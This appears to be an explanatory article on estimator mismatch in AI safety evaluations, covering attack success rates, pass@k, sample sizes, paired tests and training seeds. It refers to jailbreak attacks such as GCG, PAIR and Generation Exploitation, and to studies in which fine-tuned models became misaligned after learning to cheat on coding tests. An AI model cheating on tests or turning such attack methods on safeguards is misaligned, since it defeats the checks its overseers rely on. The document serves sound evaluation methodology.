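# Estimator mismatch between compared conditions in AI safety research

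## What an evaluation score estimates and when two scores are comparable

Much of the evidence in AI safety research comes from comparisons. A developer might compare a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests with the version from before that training. Other researchers compare two attack methods, or models from two companies. Each side gets a score from a test, and readers take the gap between the scores as a difference between the models or attacks. Estimator mismatch is a difference in how the two scores were measured that can change this gap by itself. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each experiment measured and which claims that supports.

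Suppose a company wants to know whether safety training made its model less willing to help with crimes, but a bug kept the training from changing the model. Both before and after the training, the model gives a harmful answer to each of 200 test requests with probability 5%. Before the training, one team sends each request ten times and counts the attack as a success if any of the ten answers gives real help. Its score is 40%, because the probability of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. After the training, a second team sends each request only once and gets a score of 5%, so the 35-point drop comes entirely from the difference in the number of tries.

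The example contains most of the vocabulary that the subject needs.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One of the conditions in a comparison | The model before training is one arm, the model after training the other |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of a model at one point in its training | The two files that the teams tested, identical because of the bug |
| Judge | The person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful | A second language model that reads each answer and marks it |
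| Attack success rate | The share of harmful requests for which a test obtained an answer that the judge calls harmful | 80 of 200 requests, or 40%, with ten tries each |
| Temperature | A setting for how random the model's choice of words is | Above zero, so the same request can draw a refusal on one try and help on the next |
| Estimand | The true quantity that a score should reveal | The chance that one answer to a random harmful request is harmful: 5% |
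| Estimator | The whole recipe that turns model outputs into a score, from prompts and settings to judge and averaging | "Send 200 requests ten times each and count those with any harmful answer" |
| Bias | The distance between a recipe's average score and the estimand | 35 points for the ten-try recipe |
| Variance | How widely the score scatters when a team repeats the same recipe | The one-try test might give 4% on Monday and 7% on Tuesday |

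Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), trial planners first define the estimand, then choose an estimator to fit it. The estimator produces the estimate. By contrast, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, often go straight from a loose notion such as "safety" to prompts, judges and a table of success rates, without defining what the rates measure.

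The same set of runs can then yield quite different scores. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed public results for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. On one benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points compared with scoring a single attempt. On another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

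Even a plain average score can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to account for which questions happened to be included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider set.

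### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for comparing one attack success rate with another. Conceptual coherence requires the estimands to be comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim. Measurement validity requires each score to be a sound measurement of its own estimand.

In an imaginary study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. The new jailbreak clearly succeeded more often in those runs. Calling it "better" is a larger claim, because it covers requests the team never tried and assumes that the success rate is a good measure of which jailbreak is better. A clinical trial raises the same questions. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of patients on standard care survive three years, doctors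 still have to ask whether the result extends to other patients and whether side effects outweigh the benefit.

Now suppose the trial reports two-year survival under the treatment but three-year survival under standard care, the control. The control patients had an extra year in which to die. If the treatment has no effect and a fifth of the surviving patients in both groups die each year, two-year survival is 64% and three-year survival is 51%, so the treatment appears to save 13 patients in every 100. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the gap.

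Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of jailbreaks in which one method had 392 answers per prompt in which to succeed and the other had one. The name "attack success rate" makes such mismatches easy to miss because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the figure is usually the share of goals the attacker reached within the number of attacks the study allowed. They list six distinct estimands that are, or could be, called attack success rate.

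Measurement validity can fail even when the estimands agree, and using the same procedure for both conditions does not guarantee it. For example, a developer may run the same benchmark on an old and a new version of its system, unaware that the new version's training data included the benchmark's questions. The new version's score then partly measures memory. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. To measure toxic speech by a system deployed in Canada, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts in English and French. When two procedures differ, evaluators should therefore work out how the difference affects the gap between the scores.

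### Noise and changed estimands

The score of an arm is the sum of three parts: the true quantity $\theta$ that the researcher cares about, the bias $b$ of the recipe, and a random error $e$ that averages out to zero over repetitions. The gap between arms A and B is then

$$S_A - S_B = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

The researcher wants the first bracket. More data shrinks the last bracket and leaves the middle one as it was.

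Some differences between recipes change only the size of the random error. Suppose one team tests its arm on 200 requests and the other uses 2,000 from the same pool, with one answer to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool and the score as an estimate of the pool's average. For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of questions. With a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 200 requests and 0.5 for 2,000. Both tests have an expected score of 5%, so the comparison is fair as long as its error bars reflect the smaller test's larger random error.

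Comparing a ten-try score with a one-try score for two copies of the same model produces a spurious gap of 35 points, which does not shrink as the number of requests grows. The gap's standard error is about 3.8 points with 200 requests and 0.4 with 20,000, so a significance test would reject chance in the small study and overwhelmingly in the large one. Whether to call this bias or a changed estimand depends on the claim. If the claim is about single answers, the ten-try score has a bias of 35 points. If each score is taken as an estimate for its own number of tries, both are accurate, but they estimate different quantities.

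The same problem is well documented in opinion research. In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared its estimates with official counts and found them 17 percentage points too high by mid-May, with margins of error too small to see on a chart. In April, the survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Another survey, which recruited more carefully but had only about 1,000 responses per wave, was off by 4.2 points in May.

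It is not always obvious whether a change in settings affects only the noise in a score or also the quantity the score estimates. Lowering the temperature can do both. At temperature zero the model (nearly) always gives its most likely answer, which reduces noise but can also change the expected score. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. With normal sampling, its expected score is 2/3. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half. Those are three quarters of the questions, so the expected score rises to 3/4, an increase of about eight points.

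Noise can also create bias when developers choose which score to report based on the results. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users vote between the answers of two models. Some developers tested many private versions of their models there and published only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several noisy scores has a higher expected value than any single one, even if all the versions are equally good.

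### The A/A test

These cases differ in whether the expected gap would be zero if both arms held the same model. This check comes from website testing, where an A/B test shows two versions of a page to two random groups of users. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend that companies also run regular A/A tests, in which both groups see the same page, so any detected effect is a false alarm. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 5% of A/A tests should produce a false alarm, and a much higher share points to a fault in the system.

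For model comparisons, the A/A test runs one model through both arms' evaluation procedures. The expected gap between the two scores can often be worked out without running the test. It is zero when one arm uses 200 requests and the other uses 2,000, 35 points when one arm gets ten tries and the other gets one, and eight points in Miller's temperature example.

Even when the expected gap is zero, a single A/A run will almost never give a gap of exactly zero. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B in Chatbot Arena in March 2025. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so chance is enough to explain the gap without any fault in the recipe. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, makes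 the general point that a model's score can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models.

Other A/A gaps do come from the recipe. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models improve when they train on their own answers, and put an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests as the trained models. One test used a single temperature-zero answer to each of 200 mathematics problems. Between two evaluations, the untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and learn to solve six others. Most of these flips came from how the server processes many requests together. Because a count of changed problems can never be negative, random flips in both directions add to it, whereas they would largely cancel out in an average.

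A second statistic in the same study was even further off. It counts a problem as newly within reach if the base model failed it on all 128 tries and the trained model solved it at least once. In an A/A comparison, which compares the untrained model with itself, the model "gained" 7 of 25 hard competition problems. The rule selects problems that had no lucky successes in the first round of tries, so luck in the second round can only add to the count. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false gains to zero in that comparison, but the rate was 5.8% over the 110 A/A comparisons that the data allowed. A single A/A run is therefore also a noisy measurement, and the study counts relying on one as a separate failure.

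### When a shared error cancels

The middle bracket in the formula for the gap is zero if both arms have the same bias. Kohavi and Longbotham rely on this when they advise experimenters to control every factor they are not testing, so that it affects both groups equally and drops out of the estimated effect. A crude judge or a dated set of prompts may therefore bias both scores without biasing the comparison between them.

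The error cancels exactly only if it adds the same number of points to each arm, which often isn't possible with percentages because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. For example, both arms might use a prompt wording that multiplies any model's odds of a harmful answer by four, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| True rates, arms A and B | True gap | Measured rates | Measured gap |
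|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 30 points | 80% and 50% | 30 points |
| 90% and 60% | 30 points | 97.3% and 85.7% | 11.6 points |
| 4% and 1% | 3 points | 14.3% and 3.9% | 10.4 points |

In the first row the error cancels. Near the ceiling it hides most of the difference between the arms, and near the floor, where well-trained models tend to score on simple safety tests, it more than triples the measured difference. The order of the arms is the same in all three rows, so it would be sound to conclude that A is worse than B, but not that A is worse by ten points.

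Errors that depend on the model are harder to deal with because they can reverse the models' ranking. A judge may misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's. When Xu and colleagues applied the same limit on answer length to every arm, the arm trained on a stronger model's answers appeared to damage existing skills the most, although it was actually the most effective. Errors can also change between a "before" and an "after" measurement. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated the rise in vaccination.

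An A/A test cannot detect this kind of error because it compares a model with itself. An error that varies between models is then the same on both arms, so the expected gap is zero. Measuring the error separately on each arm avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues did this easily for the length limit by logging how many of each checkpoint's answers it cut off.

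## Unequal numbers of prompts, samples and training runs

The amount of data behind each arm often differs. A team might have old results for its baseline on 400 harmful requests but test a newly trained model on only 20, because a person has to read every answer. As with the tests of 200 and 2,000 requests above, this changes only the random error if the score is the plain share of harmful answers. With one answer to each of $n_A$ and $n_B$ separately drawn requests, and true rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the standard error of the gap is

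$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

If both true rates are 3%, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 percentage points with 400 requests in the baseline and 20 in the other condition. Nearly all of that error comes from the smaller condition, so raising the baseline to 40,000 requests would only reduce it to 3.8 points. Splitting the original 420 requests evenly would reduce it to 1.7 points.

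Suppose the baseline gives 12 harmful answers in 400 (3%) and the treatment, the model with new safety training, gives 0 in 20. This is weak evidence that the training removed the behaviour. If the training had no effect, 20 requests would still produce no harmful answers with probability $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. Even if it had doubled the rate to 6%, this would happen 29% of the time. At a true rate of 3%, the small test gives 0% more often than any other result, but it is still unbiased because its other results are all 5% or more, which brings the average up to 3%.

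Software that substitutes the observed rates for the true ones in the formula greatly overstates the evidence in this example. The treatment's observed rate is zero, so its term is also zero, which shrinks the standard error to 0.85 points and makes the three-point gap look highly significant ($p \approx 0.0004$). A test that estimates one common rate from both arms gives $p \approx 0.43$.

### Zero counts and rare failures

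Miller's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

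The same interval is less reliable when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 3%, the interval from 100 prompts contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, because a test with zero or one failure gives an interval that ends below 3%. With zero failures, the interval has no width. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers to estimate how much the score varies, has the same problem, since resampling 20 safe answers produces only safe answers.

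Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 0 failures in 20, both have an upper limit of about 16%. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple method for tests with thousands, so they disagree less than they seem to. But a safety test can have 1,000 prompts and only two failures, and the bell curve is then a poor approximation.

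The rule of three says that after 0 failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$. It comes from setting the probability of no failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$, since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The bound is 15% for 20 trials (13.9% without the approximation) and 0.3% for 1,000. The treatment arm needs 99 requests with no failures to rule out a rate of 3%.

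Zero counts also cause trouble for ratios, such as "ten times fewer failures", because researchers cannot divide by zero. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to each arm. This turns 0 in 20 into $0.5/21$, or 2.4%, but 0 in 1,000 into $0.5/1001$, or 0.05%. Against the baseline's adjusted rate of 3.1%, training then appears to cut failures by about a quarter in the smaller test and 62-fold in the larger one, even though there were no failures in either.

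With this kind of smoothing, unequal sample sizes also bias the comparison. If the true rate is 3% in both arms, the expected smoothed score is 5.2% with 20 requests and 3.1% with 400, so an A/A test would show a gap of about two points. Reporting the raw counts with an interval for each arm is safer.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Teams can easily get more data by sending each prompt several times. The average over all answers estimates the one-shot rate, which is the chance that a single answer to a random prompt is harmful, whether each prompt gets one answer or ten. (Scores that count a prompt as failed if any answer is harmful do depend on the number of answers.) But 100 prompts with 10 answers each do not amount to 1,000 independent observations. If a model has refused a request nine times, a tenth refusal adds little information about how it treats other requests.

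Let $K$ be the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same prompt. For harmful-or-not outcomes, $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. The variance of the score is then larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (K-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of answers by $D$ gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The table shows this for 100 prompts with 10 answers each and a true rate of 5%.

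| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.0 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 points |

Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, which makes the correlation $\rho$ one third. Going from one answer per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so 100 such prompts never give a more precise estimate than 300 independent answers. The correlation is high when a model refuses most requests every time and answers a few nearly every time. At temperature zero it is close to 1, so repeats barely reduce the variance.

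Related prompts cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. But Miller's correction still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model with explicit terms for the differences between questions.

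Unequal repeats within an arm can also introduce bias. Suppose a model gives harmful answers half the time on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the other 90, so its rate with one sample per prompt is 5%. A team samples the 10 prompts 50 times each because it finds them interesting, and samples the rest 5 times each. About 250 of the resulting 950 answers are harmful, so a plain average over answers gives 26%. Averaging within each prompt first, and then across prompts, gives 5%.

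Collecting more prompts and answers does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge model and prompt wording. Messing (2026) estimated this uncertainty in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. For a safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The correction makes the standard error too large for a claim about one fixed set of judges, and an error shared by both conditions may partly cancel in the difference between their scores.

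### Pairing the arms on the same prompts

If both arms answer the same prompts, researchers can subtract the scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error from the differences. Prompts that are hard for both models then no longer add noise to the comparison. With $r$ as the correlation between the two arms' scores across prompts,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

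When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the gap. (Miller gives a reduction of one third for such a case, but this is an arithmetic slip. It also affects the estimate that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, which should be about 727.)

For example, suppose the baseline gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 prompts and the treatment to 10. An unpaired test gives $p \approx 0.06$. If the treatment's ten failures all occur on prompts where the baseline also failed, the models differ on ten prompts and the treatment does better on all ten. A paired test then gives $p \approx 0.002$, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally safe. If instead the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the treatment did better on 20 and worse on 10, and the paired test gives $p \approx 0.10$. A reader who sees only the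 totals cannot tell these two cases apart.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that combining pairing with repeated answers lets researchers detect much smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't correct for groups of related questions, so the gain in safety tests could be different.

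Pairing also works when the arms are different versions of the same request. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) wrote each harmful request in five versions that varied in language and style, and sent them to 18 models. Requests in the style of a formal Bengali newspaper report drew at least partly harmful answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for casual Bengali messages. The team had 15,822 responses, but it compared versions of the same request and treated each underlying request as one unit.

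Many published comparisons use small prompt sets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that commonly used public safety datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks tested on separate sets of 150 prompts would need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

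Their main example is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. OpenAI reported that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers than existing models and also refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts behind a published chart by measuring its pixels, and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Public dataset | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
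|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: harmful requests handled safely | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest: harmless requests not refused | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

A claim of improvement on both measures requires both differences to hold, and these datasets alone do not establish that at the usual 5% level. The StrongREJECT result also depends on the automated judge. With human labels, the models scored 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38.

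The reanalysis does not refute the original claim. Beyer and colleagues consider OpenAI's findings sound because the company also used larger internal datasets. Their tests are also unpaired, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 requests and Claude 28. A paired test would give $p \approx 0.002$ if all of o1's 18 were among Claude's 28, and about 0.18 if none were. The overlap can be determined only from the results for individual prompts, which a chart of averages doesn't contain.

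### Training runs as a unit of replication

All of these standard errors concern particular trained models. A claim about a training method or a dataset covers more, because another run of the same method would produce a somewhat different model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed controls. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the average over $R$ runs has a variance of

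$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \text{the variance from prompts and answers}.$$

More prompts shrink the last term but leave the first as it was.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this spread in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They further trained (fine-tuned) two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through the data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this spread came from random variation in the sampled answers. When the team tested the same model five times, scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so equal numbers of answers need not give the two arms equal precision.

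The choice of training seed can also change a study's conclusion. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds each. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned with both seeds for only two models, and with just one seed for three more. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant), so a study with one seed could have reported either result. The two runs may not truly differ, however, because noise in the evaluation can also put one result above the significance threshold and the other below it.

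The effect of the training seed varies between tests. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences were more common than chance would produce, and on another they were less common. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the largest difference in scores shrank steadily as the evaluation sample grew, and changes to the learning schedule had little effect. Much of the apparent variation between runs may therefore be evaluation noise, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

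Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to analyse several runs per arm. They tested whether training models on documents that present cheating on coding tests as acceptable would keep the models from becoming more broadly misaligned when they later learned to cheat. The documents made the models more misaligned. The error bars in the main chart pool the evaluation samples from all runs, which they note can understate the variation between runs, so an appendix reduces each run to a single score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

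If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to have the highest scores. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, so the probability of this complete separation is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value possible with so few runs. A two-sided test of this kind can't give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per arm, or below 0.03 with four, however large the gap. Tests that assume scores follow a bell curve can reach significance with fewer runs, but a handful of runs is too few to check that assumption.

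One run per arm is enough when the claim concerns those particular models, such as when a company must choose which of two finished models to release. One run can also show that a method can produce some behaviour. It is too few to show that one method is generally safer than another, because a single run gives no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. Previous studies can sometimes supply that estimate. If similar runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what a nine-point spread among five runs suggests, two single runs must differ by about 11 points before seed variation becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs per arm, a difference of 5 points is enough. When even a second run is too expensive, researchers can limit the claim to the models they tested.

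Extra seeds do not help if one arm trained for longer than the other, because every pair of runs has the same difference in training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models about every five steps during 40 steps of training. In the runs that ended up misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant effect ranged from step 8 to step 36. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end. If a researcher stopped one arm at step 8 and trained the other to step 40 on the same data, the second would look like the more dangerous method.

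Matching the number of steps may not be enough either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss, the model's error on its training data, fell. Two arms with different datasets or learning rates can reach very different losses after the same number of steps. It also isn't certain in advance whether more training will raise or lower misalignment. Fraser and colleagues cite one earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes through the data, and another in which it tended to rise. In their own experiments it rose or stayed level. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses the problem by using a single fine-tuning and evaluation procedure for eight models and thirteen datasets, and it adds matched benign training data as a control for the effects of fine-tuning itself.

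## Unequal numbers of attempts per prompt

If a score counts a prompt as a failure when any of its answers is harmful, extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it, as in the earlier example with ten tries. Researchers call this any-of-k rate pass@k in tests of ability and ASR@k (for attack success rate) in tests of safety, where $k$ is the number of attempts.

If prompt $i$ draws a harmful answer with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts are harmless with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Over $T$ prompts, the any-of-k rate is therefore

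$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) illustrates this definition with two models that both score 50% on a single attempt. One solves every problem half the time, and the other solves half the problems every time, so more attempts help only the first. The same applies to failures, as the table shows for three models with a one-shot rate of 20%.

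| Where the harmful answers occur | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fifth of the prompts, every time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On two fifths of the prompts, half the time | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| On every prompt, one time in five | 20% | 36% | 89% | 100% |

The first model's score never rises because each prompt either fails on the first attempt or never fails. These two extremes are the limits, so a one-shot rate of $m$ can become an any-of-k rate anywhere from $m$ to $1-(1-m)^k$. Readers therefore can't convert a published one-shot rate into an any-of-10 rate without the rates for individual prompts.

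The ranking of two arms can also change with $k$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt was ahead at 15 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal in tests of reasoning. Models trained with rewards for correct answers beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$.

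### Estimating the rate from a larger sample

The simplest way to measure an any-of-5 rate is to send each prompt five times and count the prompts that draw a harmful answer. The resulting estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each prompt contributes only a yes or a no. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used a more precise method for OpenAI's programming model Codex. They sampled 200 answers per problem and calculated how often a random selection of $k$ of them would include a success.

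Suppose $c$ of the $n$ answers to a prompt are successes (for an attack, harmful answers). There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain no success. The estimate for the prompt is then

$$\hat{A}_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad n \ge k.$$

The estimator is unbiased because any $k$ of $n$ independent answers have the same distribution as $k$ fresh ones. With ten answers, one of them harmful, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 126 of them leave out the harmful answer, so the estimate is 0.50.

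Estimating the one-shot rate $p$ as $c/n$ and plugging it into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a lower figure, which in the same example is $1-0.9^5$, or 0.41. The formula assumes draws with replacement, so the same harmless answer can come up twice among the five, leaving fewer chances to draw the harmful one.

If the true one-shot rate is 10%, the shortcut gives 0.35 when averaged over all possible results, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.41, the correct any-of-5 rate. The shortcut also gives 0.41 when exactly one of the ten answers is harmful, but 35% of the time none are, and both methods then give zero. The shortcut's estimates for results with two or more harmful answers are too low to offset those zeros.

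The shortcut's bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so it creates a mismatch when the arms have different numbers of answers. *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, notes that the StarCoder study used 200 answers per problem for open models but 20 for models it reached through an online interface. If the one-shot rate were 10% on every problem, the shortcut would give an any-of-5 rate of about 38% from 20 answers and 41% from 200. The unbiased estimator has the same expected value for both, though it is noisier with the smaller sample.

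Ecologists had already met this problem when they compared the number of species in collections of different sizes. A larger collection usually contains more species, even if both come from the same forest. Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, gives a formula for the expected number of species in a random sample of $n$ individuals from a collection of $N$:

$$E(S_n) = \sum_i \left[1 - \frac{\binom{N-N_i}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right],$$

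where $N_i$ is the number of individuals of species $i$. Each term is the chance that the sample contains the species at least once, just as Chen and colleagues' formula gives the chance that a selection contains at least one success. Hurlbert's example has 70 species among 1,013 individuals in one collection and 65 among 780 in the other. The formula gives the number of species to expect if the first collection also had only 780 individuals.

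Ecologists call this rarefaction. Colwell et al., in *Ecology*, discuss a version for repeated samples that is even closer to the AI case. One attempt at every prompt corresponds to one sample, and the prompts that fail to the species found in it. Hurlbert also warns that one collection can have more species than another at a small sample size and fewer at a larger one, and recommends comparing the whole curves.

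### Bringing both arms to a common k

To match the two arms, researchers should score both at the same $k$, which can be no larger than the number of answers per prompt in the arm with fewer. If a baseline has 10 answers per prompt and a newly trained model has 50, they can apply the unbiased estimator to both at any $k$ up to 10. If one arm has a single answer per prompt, the only common value is $k = 1$, and the other arm's score is the plain average over its answers.

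Comparing conditions at the same number of attempts, $k$, requires a record of every attempt. Many attacks stop at the first success, but the log still includes the number of the successful attempt, so the any-of-5 rate is the share of prompts with a success by the fifth attempt. When an attack adapts to earlier refusals, researchers should use the first $k$ attempts in order, because a random selection would include later attempts that built on more refusals.

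Scores with the same name can treat attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" had two meanings in the jailbreak literature. One study used it for the share of requests on which at least one of the available attacks worked, and another used it for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. If 50 templates each worked on a different 2% of requests, the first score would be 100% and the second 2%.

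Even the same $k$ can represent different amounts of effort. In one arm of the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), each request had only one wording, and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The hundred attempts differed only through small effects of server batching, so they were nearly the same attempt repeated. The proposed check is to divide the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments, where the attempts did differ.

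The amount of computation may differ even more than the number of answers. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the attack GCG, at its default settings, uses 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per prompt before the target model gives its one answer. Another attack, PAIR, draws up to 60 answers from the target but uses only about 60,000 passes, not counting the judge. Matching the two by answers would favour GCG, while matching them by computation would favour PAIR. The better choice depends on whether the attacker is limited by access to the target or by computing power.

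### The 392-to-one comparison

The comparison of 392 answers with one, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, against GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG got one. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge then decided whether that answer was harmful.

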